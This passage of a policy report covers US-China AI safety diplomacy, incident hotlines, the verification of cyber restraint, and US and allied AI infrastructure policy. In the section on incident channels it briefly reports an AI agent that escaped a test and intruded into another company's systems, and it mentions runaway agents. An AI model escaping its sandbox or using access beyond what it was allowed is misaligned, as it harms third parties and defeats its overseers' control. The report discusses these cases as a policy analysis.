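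Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is compatible with this, but the Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

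Even Bessent's description varies. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another that they should be involved before any "major military operation". Under the second, looser version, an armed force could let drones choose their own targets in a border skirmish too small to count as major. "Involved" is also a weak requirement. People approved each break-in during the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, so an army could run the same campaign and truthfully report that humans had been involved.

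Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Publishing a text on the military understanding would be more useful than discussing it again.

### Three different aims

Officials use "AI safety" and "AI risk" for three different problems: keeping strong models away from criminals and terrorists; managing accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a system without being told to; and restraining the American and Chinese governments themselves. The table shows which of these the bilateral talks have covered.

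| Meeting | Criminals and terrorists | Accidents | Conduct of the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | Nothing | Nothing directly | Human control over nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Main subject, according to Bessent | Not specified | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Possible topic for the dialogue | Incident channel, with no agreed threshold | Nothing |
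| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing announced | General call from Xi | Humans in military decisions, according to Bessent |

Accidents are the easiest problem to cooperate on. The country where an accident starts doesn't want anyone to mistake it for an attack, and the country it reaches wants a warning. The US and China also both want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, though they would disagree about who should give up what. Restraint is much harder to agree on, because each government would have to give up something it finds useful and trust the other to do the same.

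Progress on one of these is easy to mistake for progress on another. In September Bessent listed runaway agents and non-state actors together as risks on which he wanted common protocols, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. His list did not include state attacks, so the dialogue could achieve everything he described and leave both governments as free to hack each other as they are now.

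### What an incident channel can do

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a text link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a teletype link, partly because people are less likely to misunderstand a written message than a spoken one.

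The US–China AI channel is at best comparable to the US–Soviet hotline in 1963, when the agreement that set it up didn't specify when either country had to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war.

A recent accident shows how it might help. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Suppose it had entered a Chinese cloud company's network instead. The Chinese defenders would have seen a skilled intrusion from American servers and might well have blamed American intelligence. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, warns of this confusion between a malfunction and an attack. With a working channel, OpenAI would tell US officials, who would tell Beijing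 when the intrusion began and which addresses and accounts the agent was using, so that the Chinese company could shut it out.

An intelligence agency could send the same message as a cover story after being caught. The technical details make that lie a greater sacrifice, since a real spy who hands over a list of compromised accounts loses access to them. Beijing could also check the list against its own records within hours. Without these details, a claim that it was an accident would be weak evidence, so the two sides should agree on what an alert must contain as well as when to send one.

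Alerts also need to be quick. When a model can take over a company's network in 15 hours, an alert that waits for the next working day could arrive after the damage is done. The channel would need staff at all hours, and developers would need to report to their own government almost immediately.

A communication channel also works only if someone is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The governments could build that habit with regular test messages and with the exercises that Xiao proposes, in which both sides practice responding to an invented incident.

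In a deliberate attack, the two governments could use the channel to protest, deny responsibility or make threats. That might keep the attack from escalating into a war, but it would not stop the attack itself.

### Why restraint is hard to verify

If the two governments went further and promised not to use AI in cyberattacks on each other, each would want to know whether the other was keeping the promise.

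During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, and later treaties let inspectors visit them, but a cyberattack has nothing comparable to count. Anyone checking the promise would have to establish that an attack happened, that a particular government was behind it, and that the attackers used AI. Victims often don't notice intrusions for months, and governments can hide behind contractors. A victim also normally sees only the commands that reach its network, which might come from a model, an ordinary script or a fast human team. Only the model's operator has a record of the requests, and the operator could be the attacking government.

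Inspecting the computers would not help much. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors have some chance of noticing it. But a single AI-run attack needs so little computing that inspectors could not pick it out from the ordinary traffic of any data center. To find it, they would need to read the records of what military and intelligence agencies do with their models, and neither government would allow that. Even with the records, inspectors would struggle to tell preparations for an attack from a security test.

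An earlier promise about hacking shows how uncertain the results of such agreements can be. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The next year the security firm FireEye reported a fall in successful Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and outsiders still can't tell how much of it the agreement caused. By late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency had publicly accused China of breaking the agreement.

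A promise not to attack certain targets would be easier to check than a promise not to use certain tools. If both governments agreed not to disable hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems by any digital means, a serious breach would at least be visible, and nobody would have to prove that a model was involved. The voluntary UN norms already cover part of this. A bilateral agreement could name specific systems, apply in peacetime and wartime, and make each state responsible for what its AI agents do. It would still depend on identifying the attacker, and it would not stop either side from quietly gaining access to those systems in advance.

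Limits on development are another option, since training leaves more traces than use. But they would restrict useful models along with dangerous ones, and each side would have to let the other inspect its most valuable data centers.

### How much to ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a limited dialogue in which the two countries exchange technical best practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiating an agreement. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Such a dialogue has a good chance of surviving because neither side has to concede anything and experts can do useful work even when relations are bad. Xiao also prefers narrow topics and considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic.

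The Trump administration's position leaves little room for more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

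Others think voluntary exchanges leave out the worst dangers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former heads of government launched in September 2025, urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviors and uses. Sun wants Washington and Beijing to build on the Lima statement by agreeing on acceptable red lines for AI in nuclear command, then bring in Britain, France, Russia and the UN.

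Cai Cuihong of Fudan University adds a strategic reason for shared limits, arguing that the harder each country tries to make itself safe by getting ahead, the less safe both may become. Anthropic would disagree, since it expects talks to go best when democracies hold a clear lead. A lead gives the weaker side a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. Cai warns that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone.

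MacCarthy and Schonander's modest proposal excludes open-source policy, which determines whether anyone can download dangerous models, even though keeping those models from terrorists is supposed to be a shared interest. Its supporters should take this gap more seriously. The two governments could set aside the general argument over open models and still compare how they test a model's ability to help with biological weapons before its developer publishes the weights. Excluding export controls is easier to defend, because Beijing could otherwise demand H200 chips in return for a safety warning.

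The two approaches also conflict less than their supporters suggest. In August 1963, less than two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect cheating from outside the others' territory. They postponed a ban on underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The equivalent for AI would be to start with the technical exchange and the incident channel, and add a binding promise about a few targets without waiting for a way to verify everything else. An exchange on testing would also train the people who would later have to judge whether an incident was an accident.

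### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

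The signers promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A developer that decides outside testing isn't appropriate for a model can skip it and still keep its promise.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, which is an obvious weakness. But two leading American developers did, and they see misuse of their models before any government does. If Anthropic shared an alert about a new kind of attack with Canada and France, both countries could prepare, whatever the US government thought of the declaration. How much this helps depends on how quickly the companies send alerts and whether the US government lets them. Britain temporarily lost early access to American models in the autumn, which suggests that companies will generally comply when the White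 House asks them to withhold something.

The Call's main promises require almost nothing of a state that attacks another with AI. A signatory government could attack a neighbor's power grid with a thoroughly tested model without breaking the promise on testing. The promise of alerts might oblige it to report the incident, but a government hiding an attack is very unlikely to report it. The company that supplied the model could send the alert instead, and a shared alert would suit a case like the dispute over the dam. The signatories would benefit from an agreed procedure for such warnings, including who outside the group receives them.

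### The UN Secretary-General's call

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work of persuading governments to meet the deadline.

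Governments can already negotiate at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 along with an independent scientific panel on AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers this meeting among others. The panel can assess evidence, but it cannot inspect a data center or order a government to open its records.

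A year is very short for negotiating a treaty, but it might be enough for a political declaration or an agreement on how to report incidents if the United States took part. American participation seems unlikely under the current administration, since Guterres wants independent oversight and Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China is friendlier to UN processes, and Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards. But Beijing gives up nothing by supporting a framework in general terms while American opposition prevents serious negotiation over inspecting Chinese laboratories.

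The call imposes no duty on a state that attacks another with AI, because a Secretary-General can't make law. But the UN Charter already forbids the use of force against other states. If an AI-run attack destroyed a dam and drowned people downstream, most governments would probably treat it as a use of force, as they would a bombing. The law is less settled on an attack that shuts down banks for a week but causes no physical damage. Ordinary espionage almost certainly wouldn't count as a use of force.

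A new framework could help most by establishing the facts of an attack. An independent body might collect evidence from the victim and the model's developer, then publish a finding on where the attack came from and whether anyone had ordered it. Developers would need legal permission to hand over customer records, and the attacker would probably refuse to cooperate. Either the United States or China could also veto any penalty in the Security Council. A credible finding would still make it harder for a government to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, an excuse that an incident channel might otherwise make easier to use.

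## What United States policy documents cover

The United States has no single published plan for protecting AI infrastructure worldwide. Its policy is spread across documents and programs, of which six matter most. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan and ordered a program to export American AI, and that December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, on June 2, 2026. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, which also rescinded Biden's memorandum.

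| Requirement | 2024 memorandum (rescinded) | Action Plan, international pillar | Exports program | Pax Silica | Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute abroad and its defense | No defense plan | Promotes sales abroad; no defense plan | Sellers say who will build and run each site | Protecting infrastructure is a shared aim; no duty to defend it | Nothing | Secure computing for US agencies only |
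| Theft and copying | Study of threats to the supply chain | Allies to match American protections | Packages must include security measures | Members to protect sensitive technology | Safeguards for models lent to the government | Voluntary help for companies; security baseline for agencies |
| Allies' terms | Promises of benefit | Access for allies, pressure to follow US controls | Set deal by deal | "Mutually beneficial access", no guarantee | Nothing | A strategy for sharing findings on threats |
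| Denial of rivals | Screening of foreign investment | Chip tracking, tighter controls | Sellers must obey existing controls | Stronger enforcement of members' own rules | Nothing | Intelligence on foreign AI |
| Limits on state use | Human control of nuclear decisions, in a companion text | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prosecution of hackers who use AI | Accountability of commanders; nothing on other states |
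| Owner, money, incidents | Many deadlines, no single owner | Tasks for agencies, no budget | Commerce Department; existing lenders | State Department; $250 million intended | NSA director sets the threshold; no new money | Several offices; no budget or public incident plan |

Most of the entries are aims, or tasks for an agency, rather than rules already in force.

### Biden's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, set many deadlines. Within 120 days, the National Security Agency (NSA) had to be able to test models for cyber threats, and the State Department had to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, according to a summary in The Decoder. The Pentagon had 150 days to study whether it could develop AI jointly with allies. Biden left office 88 days after signing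 the memorandum, so all three deadlines came due under the Trump administration.

According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum was also meant to reassure allies that they would benefit from American leadership, but it did not discuss the AI deal with the Emirates.

NSM-25 went furthest on state use of AI. A companion framework barred agencies from removing humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 withdraws NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. Biden and Xi's Lima statement is still on record, but it has no legal force.

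### Selling American AI abroad

The Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. CNAS (2025) describes the third as a marked change from Biden's reliance on chip controls, because the new administration wanted other countries to build on American chips, models and applications.

The pillar contains more demands on allies than offers to them. Under it, the State Department is to write a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" with the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments. The plan should aim to stop allies from supplying adversaries with technology that Washington wants to control, according to MeriTalk. If allies sell such technology anyway, the Action Plan suggests secondary tariffs and American export rules that apply to foreign-made goods. It also recommends using location features in advanced chips to track where they end up, which would help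 against smuggling. These measures do not specify when Washington may cut off an ally.

The exports program carries out the promotional half of the pillar through business deals. Companies apply to the Commerce Department in groups, each offering a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. If Commerce selects the package, the group can seek support from government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, and a committee under the Secretary of State coordinates the financing.

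Selling complete packages could improve security, since the same group would be responsible for the building, the network and the model. But the July 2025 order that created the program has no requirements comparable to the Diffusion Rule's for guards, outside assessments and limits on data leaving a server. It also doesn't guarantee buyers continued access.

The Commerce Department asked for public comments on the program in October 2025. The order sets no target for the number or value of the packages, so the department could call almost any result a success. A better measure would be how many buyers get security and continuity terms they could not have negotiated alone.

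### Pax Silica's members and results

Pax Silica's founding members signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* on December 12, 2025. Signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognize that they need reliable supply chains. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counted 11 signatory states. After the June 2026 summit, the coalition had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

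Canada and Mexico are not members, which is odd for a coalition on American supply chains. Bean reports that critics also call the coalition unfocused, non-binding and centered on the United States. Bean still considers it the best available group of its kind.

The most relevant text for AI infrastructure is the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips, did not sign. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include any goods, software or knowledge whose theft could give a hostile actor a serious military,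 intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and computing systems.

That second definition is broad enough to cover the Amazon data centers that Iran damaged, and the signatories recognized that disruption of such systems could do them serious harm. But they did not oblige any country to defend another's data centers. They proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on "safe harbours" and supply-chain hubs. Either group could take up air defense, backup capacity or the treatment of an ally's encrypted data, and the Emirates has an obvious reason to ask for this.

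On March 26 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. That would be less than 1 percent of the price of Stargate UAE, although the department hopes to attract private and sovereign investors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

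The best-defined project is the "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying cargo that would start in Panama. It would compare shipping records with customs declarations, use AI to pick out risky shipments and speed up trusted ones. This could catch smugglers whose servers don't go where the paperwork says. The investigation into Megaspeed, though, concerns servers sent to Malaysia, so a pilot in Panama would test the software more than it would block a known smuggling route.

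The State Department gave applicants eight days in August to compete for up to $50 million. The public listing showed the program's estimated total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award.

Another project is a technology hub in the Philippines, about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people were protesting against the hub when the ten governments signed their declaration.

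Pax Silica has therefore added members and published texts much faster than it has put protections in place. That is common for a coalition less than a year old. Its working groups may still turn its principles into duties, but an ally deciding today where to put a sensitive data center can't rely on those principles.

### Executive Order 14409

Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview led to the order on frontier models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says that restricting access to that model could not solve the problem for long, because other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or soon would.

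The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a review process. It works in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development qualifies for review.
2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities on a classified benchmark.
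3. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't mention allies, and British testers could test the model between those two releases only if the US government agrees to count them as trusted partners.

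The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen. A developer can't work out on its own whether a model qualifies because the benchmark is secret, though agencies may share their assessments.

Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not ban licensing under other laws, because section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Fable and Mythos 5. Whatever the weaknesses of its legal argument, the department's letter did not contradict section 3(c). Anthropic could not have enforced the clause in court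 anyway, because the order creates no rights against the government.

The order does more for defenders in the United States. It directs CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies can look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. Allies would benefit incidentally from these repairs, since a repaired program is safer in every country that installs the update. They would benefit more if the clearinghouse warned them before attackers learned of a flaw.

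The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter criminals within reach of American police, but a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow has much less reason to fear an indictment.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting good AI models to the military and intelligence agencies quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it the administration's most comprehensive statement yet on AI in defense and intelligence. Four of the memorandum's provisions are relevant to infrastructure.

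Section 4(b) orders a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. It should include new high-security AI data centers and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. Separate government facilities could reduce the military's use of commercial buildings, which would give an enemy weaker legal grounds for attacking those buildings. But the section doesn't specify whether any sites would be abroad, and it doesn't protect commercial data centers that the government doesn't use.

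Section 4(c) is the most useful provision against theft. It orders the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to partner with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, including from distillation. The agencies may share intelligence, help vet employees, attack the companies' models in joint exercises and fund security research that companies can't do alone. RAND researchers consider similar government help necessary for the highest level of security.

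It has two big limits. A company can decline, even if its weights are as valuable to a thief as any others. The section also refers to securing "our Nation's data centers", which most naturally means those in the United States. Agencies are left to decide whether an American-owned site in Abu Dhabi counts.

Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks and guidance on basic security practices. Its stated purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", but the guidance applies to the national security agencies. It would not cover a developer's own servers unless a contract extended it to them. Contracts could do this, because the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. The government could therefore raise security at its suppliers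 without passing a new law.

The fourth provision is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". The memorandum gives no further description.

| Task | Due in 2026 | Does NSPM-11 call for publication? |
|---|---|---|
| New directive on autonomous weapons, 3(a) | September 3 | No |
| Rules for AI in national security systems, 3(c) | September 3 | No |
| Classified annex, 3(d) | September 3 | No |
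| Computing roadmap, 4(b) | September 3 | No |
| Partnerships with AI companies, 4(c) | October 3 | No |
| Joint strategy and security baseline, 5(e) | October 3 | Yes, after a White House review |
| Testing methods, 5(f) | October 3 | Where appropriate |
| Strategy for engaging allies, 4(e) | No deadline | No |

By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive on autonomous weapons, and there was no public sign that the annex or the strategy for allies was finished. This is weak evidence of delay, because officials can complete the annex without announcing it, and under NSPM-11 only the joint strategy and the testing methods are clearly meant to become public.

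### The strategy for allies

Section 4(e) is the closest either June document comes to an international strategy. It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The Secretary of State must then develop a strategy to address those threats by engaging allies and partners and sharing the findings with them "as appropriate".

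This would cover part of two requirements. If American analysts learned that a new Chinese model was very good at breaking into power grids, allies could prepare for it. Read generously, the phrase "address these threats" could also include coordinated export controls or common security standards.

Still, Section 4(e) starts from threats that foreign AI poses to the United States. It doesn't require the State Department to address an ally's fear of losing access to American AI. Nor does it require the department to say where data centers should go, who would defend them, what the United States would refrain from doing with its own models, or how much any of this would cost. The department could complete the task in full and leave most of the six requirements unaddressed.

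NSPM-11 shows that the administration understands the fear of being cut off from AI systems. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments would like much the same assurance from Washington. One week after Trump signed the memorandum, they lost access to two American models and had no say in the decision.

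The State Department has had three similar assignments. Biden asked it for a strategy on AI norms in 2024, Trump's Action Plan called for a technology diplomacy plan in 2025, and Trump asked for the strategy on foreign threats in 2026. Neither of Trump's requests had a deadline. Combining the three would be more useful than completing them separately, because the department has to persuade the same allies to adopt export controls, tell them about threats and give them terms for using American AI.

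### Does this add up to a strategy?

The administration presents its policies as one agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 lists the Action Plan, the June order and the memorandum as steps toward American dominance in AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described it at the Hudson Institute as a "new strategic concept" with three lines of effort: membership, policy and projects. CNAS also treats the Action Plan's third pillar as a strategy for promoting American AI overseas.

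Much of this reflects a consistent idea that the United States should stay ahead, sell its technology to friendly countries and use the profits to pay for the next generation. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors, and that the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China is a sign of a "moving gap" doctrine, under which selling China a chip from the previous generation is compatible with keeping the lead. That explains the H200 approvals well, but it fits less well with the November rule on rented computing, which also applies to data centers full of H200s.

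ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* proposes a broader plan that would bring in existing work, including AUKUS technology projects, NATO efforts and the minerals work of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). Mahmood calls for a comprehensive national security strategy and the Council on Foreign Relations calls for a coherent one, so both assume that the United States doesn't have one yet. Mahmood's view is especially telling because it comes from a think tank close to the administration.

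The events of June 2026 support the critics. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on June 25 that the EU had joined the coalition. At the time, the Commerce Department's order still barred EU citizens from Fable. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the State Department considered its coalition compatible with the restrictions on Anthropic. The two could be compatible if Washington had told its partners when security would override access, but it had published no such rule, so partners had to find out from the shutdown.

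The documents also give no one overall responsibility. Commerce runs the exports program and the chip controls, State runs Pax Silica, and the Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work on frontier models. The NSA director has the strongest position on technical security. The director decides which models count as covered and helps write the security baseline, and a June policy made the director national manager for the government's national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). However, as head of an intelligence agency, the director can't decide which allies get chips.

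The White House science adviser is a better candidate for coordinator because the adviser has a formal role in the computing roadmap, the partnerships with companies and the review of the security strategy. The adviser's office also published a national security science and technology strategy in August. Smith (2026) reports in *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy* that the strategy names AI, space and undersea technology as battlefield priorities. A coordinator would still need authority to settle disputes between cabinet secretaries, and the June documents do not grant it.

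GAO calls American policy on quantum computers and encryption an "emerging" strategy, and the term also fits American policy on securing AI infrastructure. The documents share some goals and assign many tasks, but they don't put anyone in charge of the whole effort, set a budget or, most importantly, rank their aims. The government wants allies to depend on American models and also wants to be able to switch those models off without notice, so it has to decide which matters more.

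Written commitments to better coordination would not guarantee much by themselves. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both find parts of NSPM-11 sensible. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts whether people will trust this administration to follow its own language on accountability. An ally promised continued access would have the same doubt.

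### What secret papers and Congress could change

The classified annex could fill some of the gaps. It might list foreign data centers that the military would help defend, or specify who takes charge when a thief copies a model's weights. Section 6 of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but the memorandum never uses the term. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may be there for the annex, which would be slight evidence that the annex covers responses to theft.

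Secrecy would work reasonably well for an incident plan, provided the companies involved had seen their part of it, but less well for defending data centers. Officials need to keep the details of air defenses secret, but a commitment to defend a data center can't reassure the host or deter an attacker unless they know about it.

Private agreements could contain good terms for individual allies, as the Gulf agreements may, but they wouldn't help a country that hadn't seen them. Limits on state use lose the most usefulness when kept secret. A classified order forbidding American agencies to let AI attack foreign hospitals would still protect patients, but rival governments would have no reason to match it. So the annex could change the American entries on defense and incidents a good deal, but those on allies and state use only a little.

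Congress could make some of the existing policies more durable. The remote-access bill the House passed in January would give controls on rented computing a firmer legal basis. Depending on its final wording, it might also strengthen the government's argument that using a hosted model is an export, which would make another shutdown like June's easier to defend in court. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's bill on distillation would help address copying. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if they aren't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

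The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy on Pax Silica, foreign AI technology and supply chains, cooperation on economic security, and American interests. The request appears in a statement accompanying the committee's spending bill for fiscal 2027. Such statements are not law, but departments usually take them seriously because the committee controls their money. Bureaucracy Times cautions that a broad strategy might not identify who receives the funds. The committee could fix that by asking for costs, deadlines and a responsible official.

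Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into the annual defense and intelligence bills, with money for computing, staff and independent evaluation. This would keep another president from ending them with one sentence, as happened to Biden's memorandum. It would also preserve NSPM-11's gaps, so Congress could first extend section 4(c) to American-owned data centers abroad and set a deadline for the Secretary of State's strategy in section 4(e).

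## What China, Britain, the EU and middle powers have

Most governments have few frontier models to protect and good reason to worry about losing access to other countries' models. China is the main exception, because it has leading developers, a chip industry and a rival that wants to slow both down. The table shows how far China, Britain, the EU and four middle powers meet the six requirements. Middle powers are states with serious AI industries that can't match the United States or China on their own. "Partly" includes draft rules and voluntary arrangements. Each entry ends with the main reason for the gap, either choice or a lack of means, including legal power.

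| Requirement | China | Britain | EU | Canada, France, South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute abroad and its defense | Absent: firms use foreign sites without a public defense plan (choice) | Partly: protection at home, nothing on sites abroad (choice) | Partly: cybersecurity law; armed defense left to members and NATO (means) | Partly: alliances, but no plan specific to AI (choice) | Partly: air defenses and a redesigned campus (means) |
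| Theft and copying | Partly: draft export controls, but leading developers publish weights (choice) | Partly: expert help; most weights are elsewhere (means) | Partly: binding duty, no fixed level of security (choice) | Partly: mostly general cybersecurity rules (choice) | Partly: promises to Washington, details unpublished (choice) |
| Allies' terms | Partly: open models, no promise of future ones (choice) | Partly: early testing, no known written guarantee (means) | Partly: shared computing, no hold on American models (means) | Partly: some computing at home, foreign chips (means) | Partly: large chip deal, licensed in stages (means) |
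| Denial of rivals | Partly: draft limits on 23 AI technologies (choice) | Partly: can block takeovers and exports (means) | Partly: common export list, national licenses (choice) | Partly: national export laws (choice) | Partly: promise to prevent diversion (choice) |
| Limits on state use | Mostly absent: human control of nuclear use (choice) | Mostly absent: nuclear pledge, voluntary code on hacking tools (choice) | Absent: AI Act exempts defense (means) | Mostly absent: voluntary promises (choice) | Absent (choice) |
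| Owner, money, incidents | Partly: fast incident reports, several ministries (choice) | Partly: well-funded testers, no single owner (choice) | Partly: AI Office, deadlines, money for sites (choice) | Partly: computing budgets, no joint incident plan (choice) | Partly: state capital, no known incident plan (choice) |

None of these governments fully meets any of the requirements. Where they lack the means to meet one, the missing piece is mostly chips or control over American models, and they can't get either by passing laws. Most of them could do more about state use of AI if they wanted to.

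### China's offer to other countries

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, including faster construction of data centers around the world, a single standard for computing power and help for developing countries that want their own AI services. On safety, the plan calls for governments to test for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also proposes platforms where countries would recognize one another's safety assessments, similar to Rasser's proposal for American allies. But it doesn't mention defending data centers or guarding model weights, sets no limits on what one state may do to another with AI, and has no deadlines or budget.

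China has since turned part of this into an institution. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The agreement's aims, as Xinhua describes them, are too general to entitle members to chips or to assistance after an attack.

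The day after the signing, Chinese ministries published a cooperation plan that includes better access to computing power, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China can't offer much computing power yet because its own developers are short of advanced chips, but it can offer models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all came out in 2026 with published weights, as Zhou (2026) notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on three eight-chip H200 servers.

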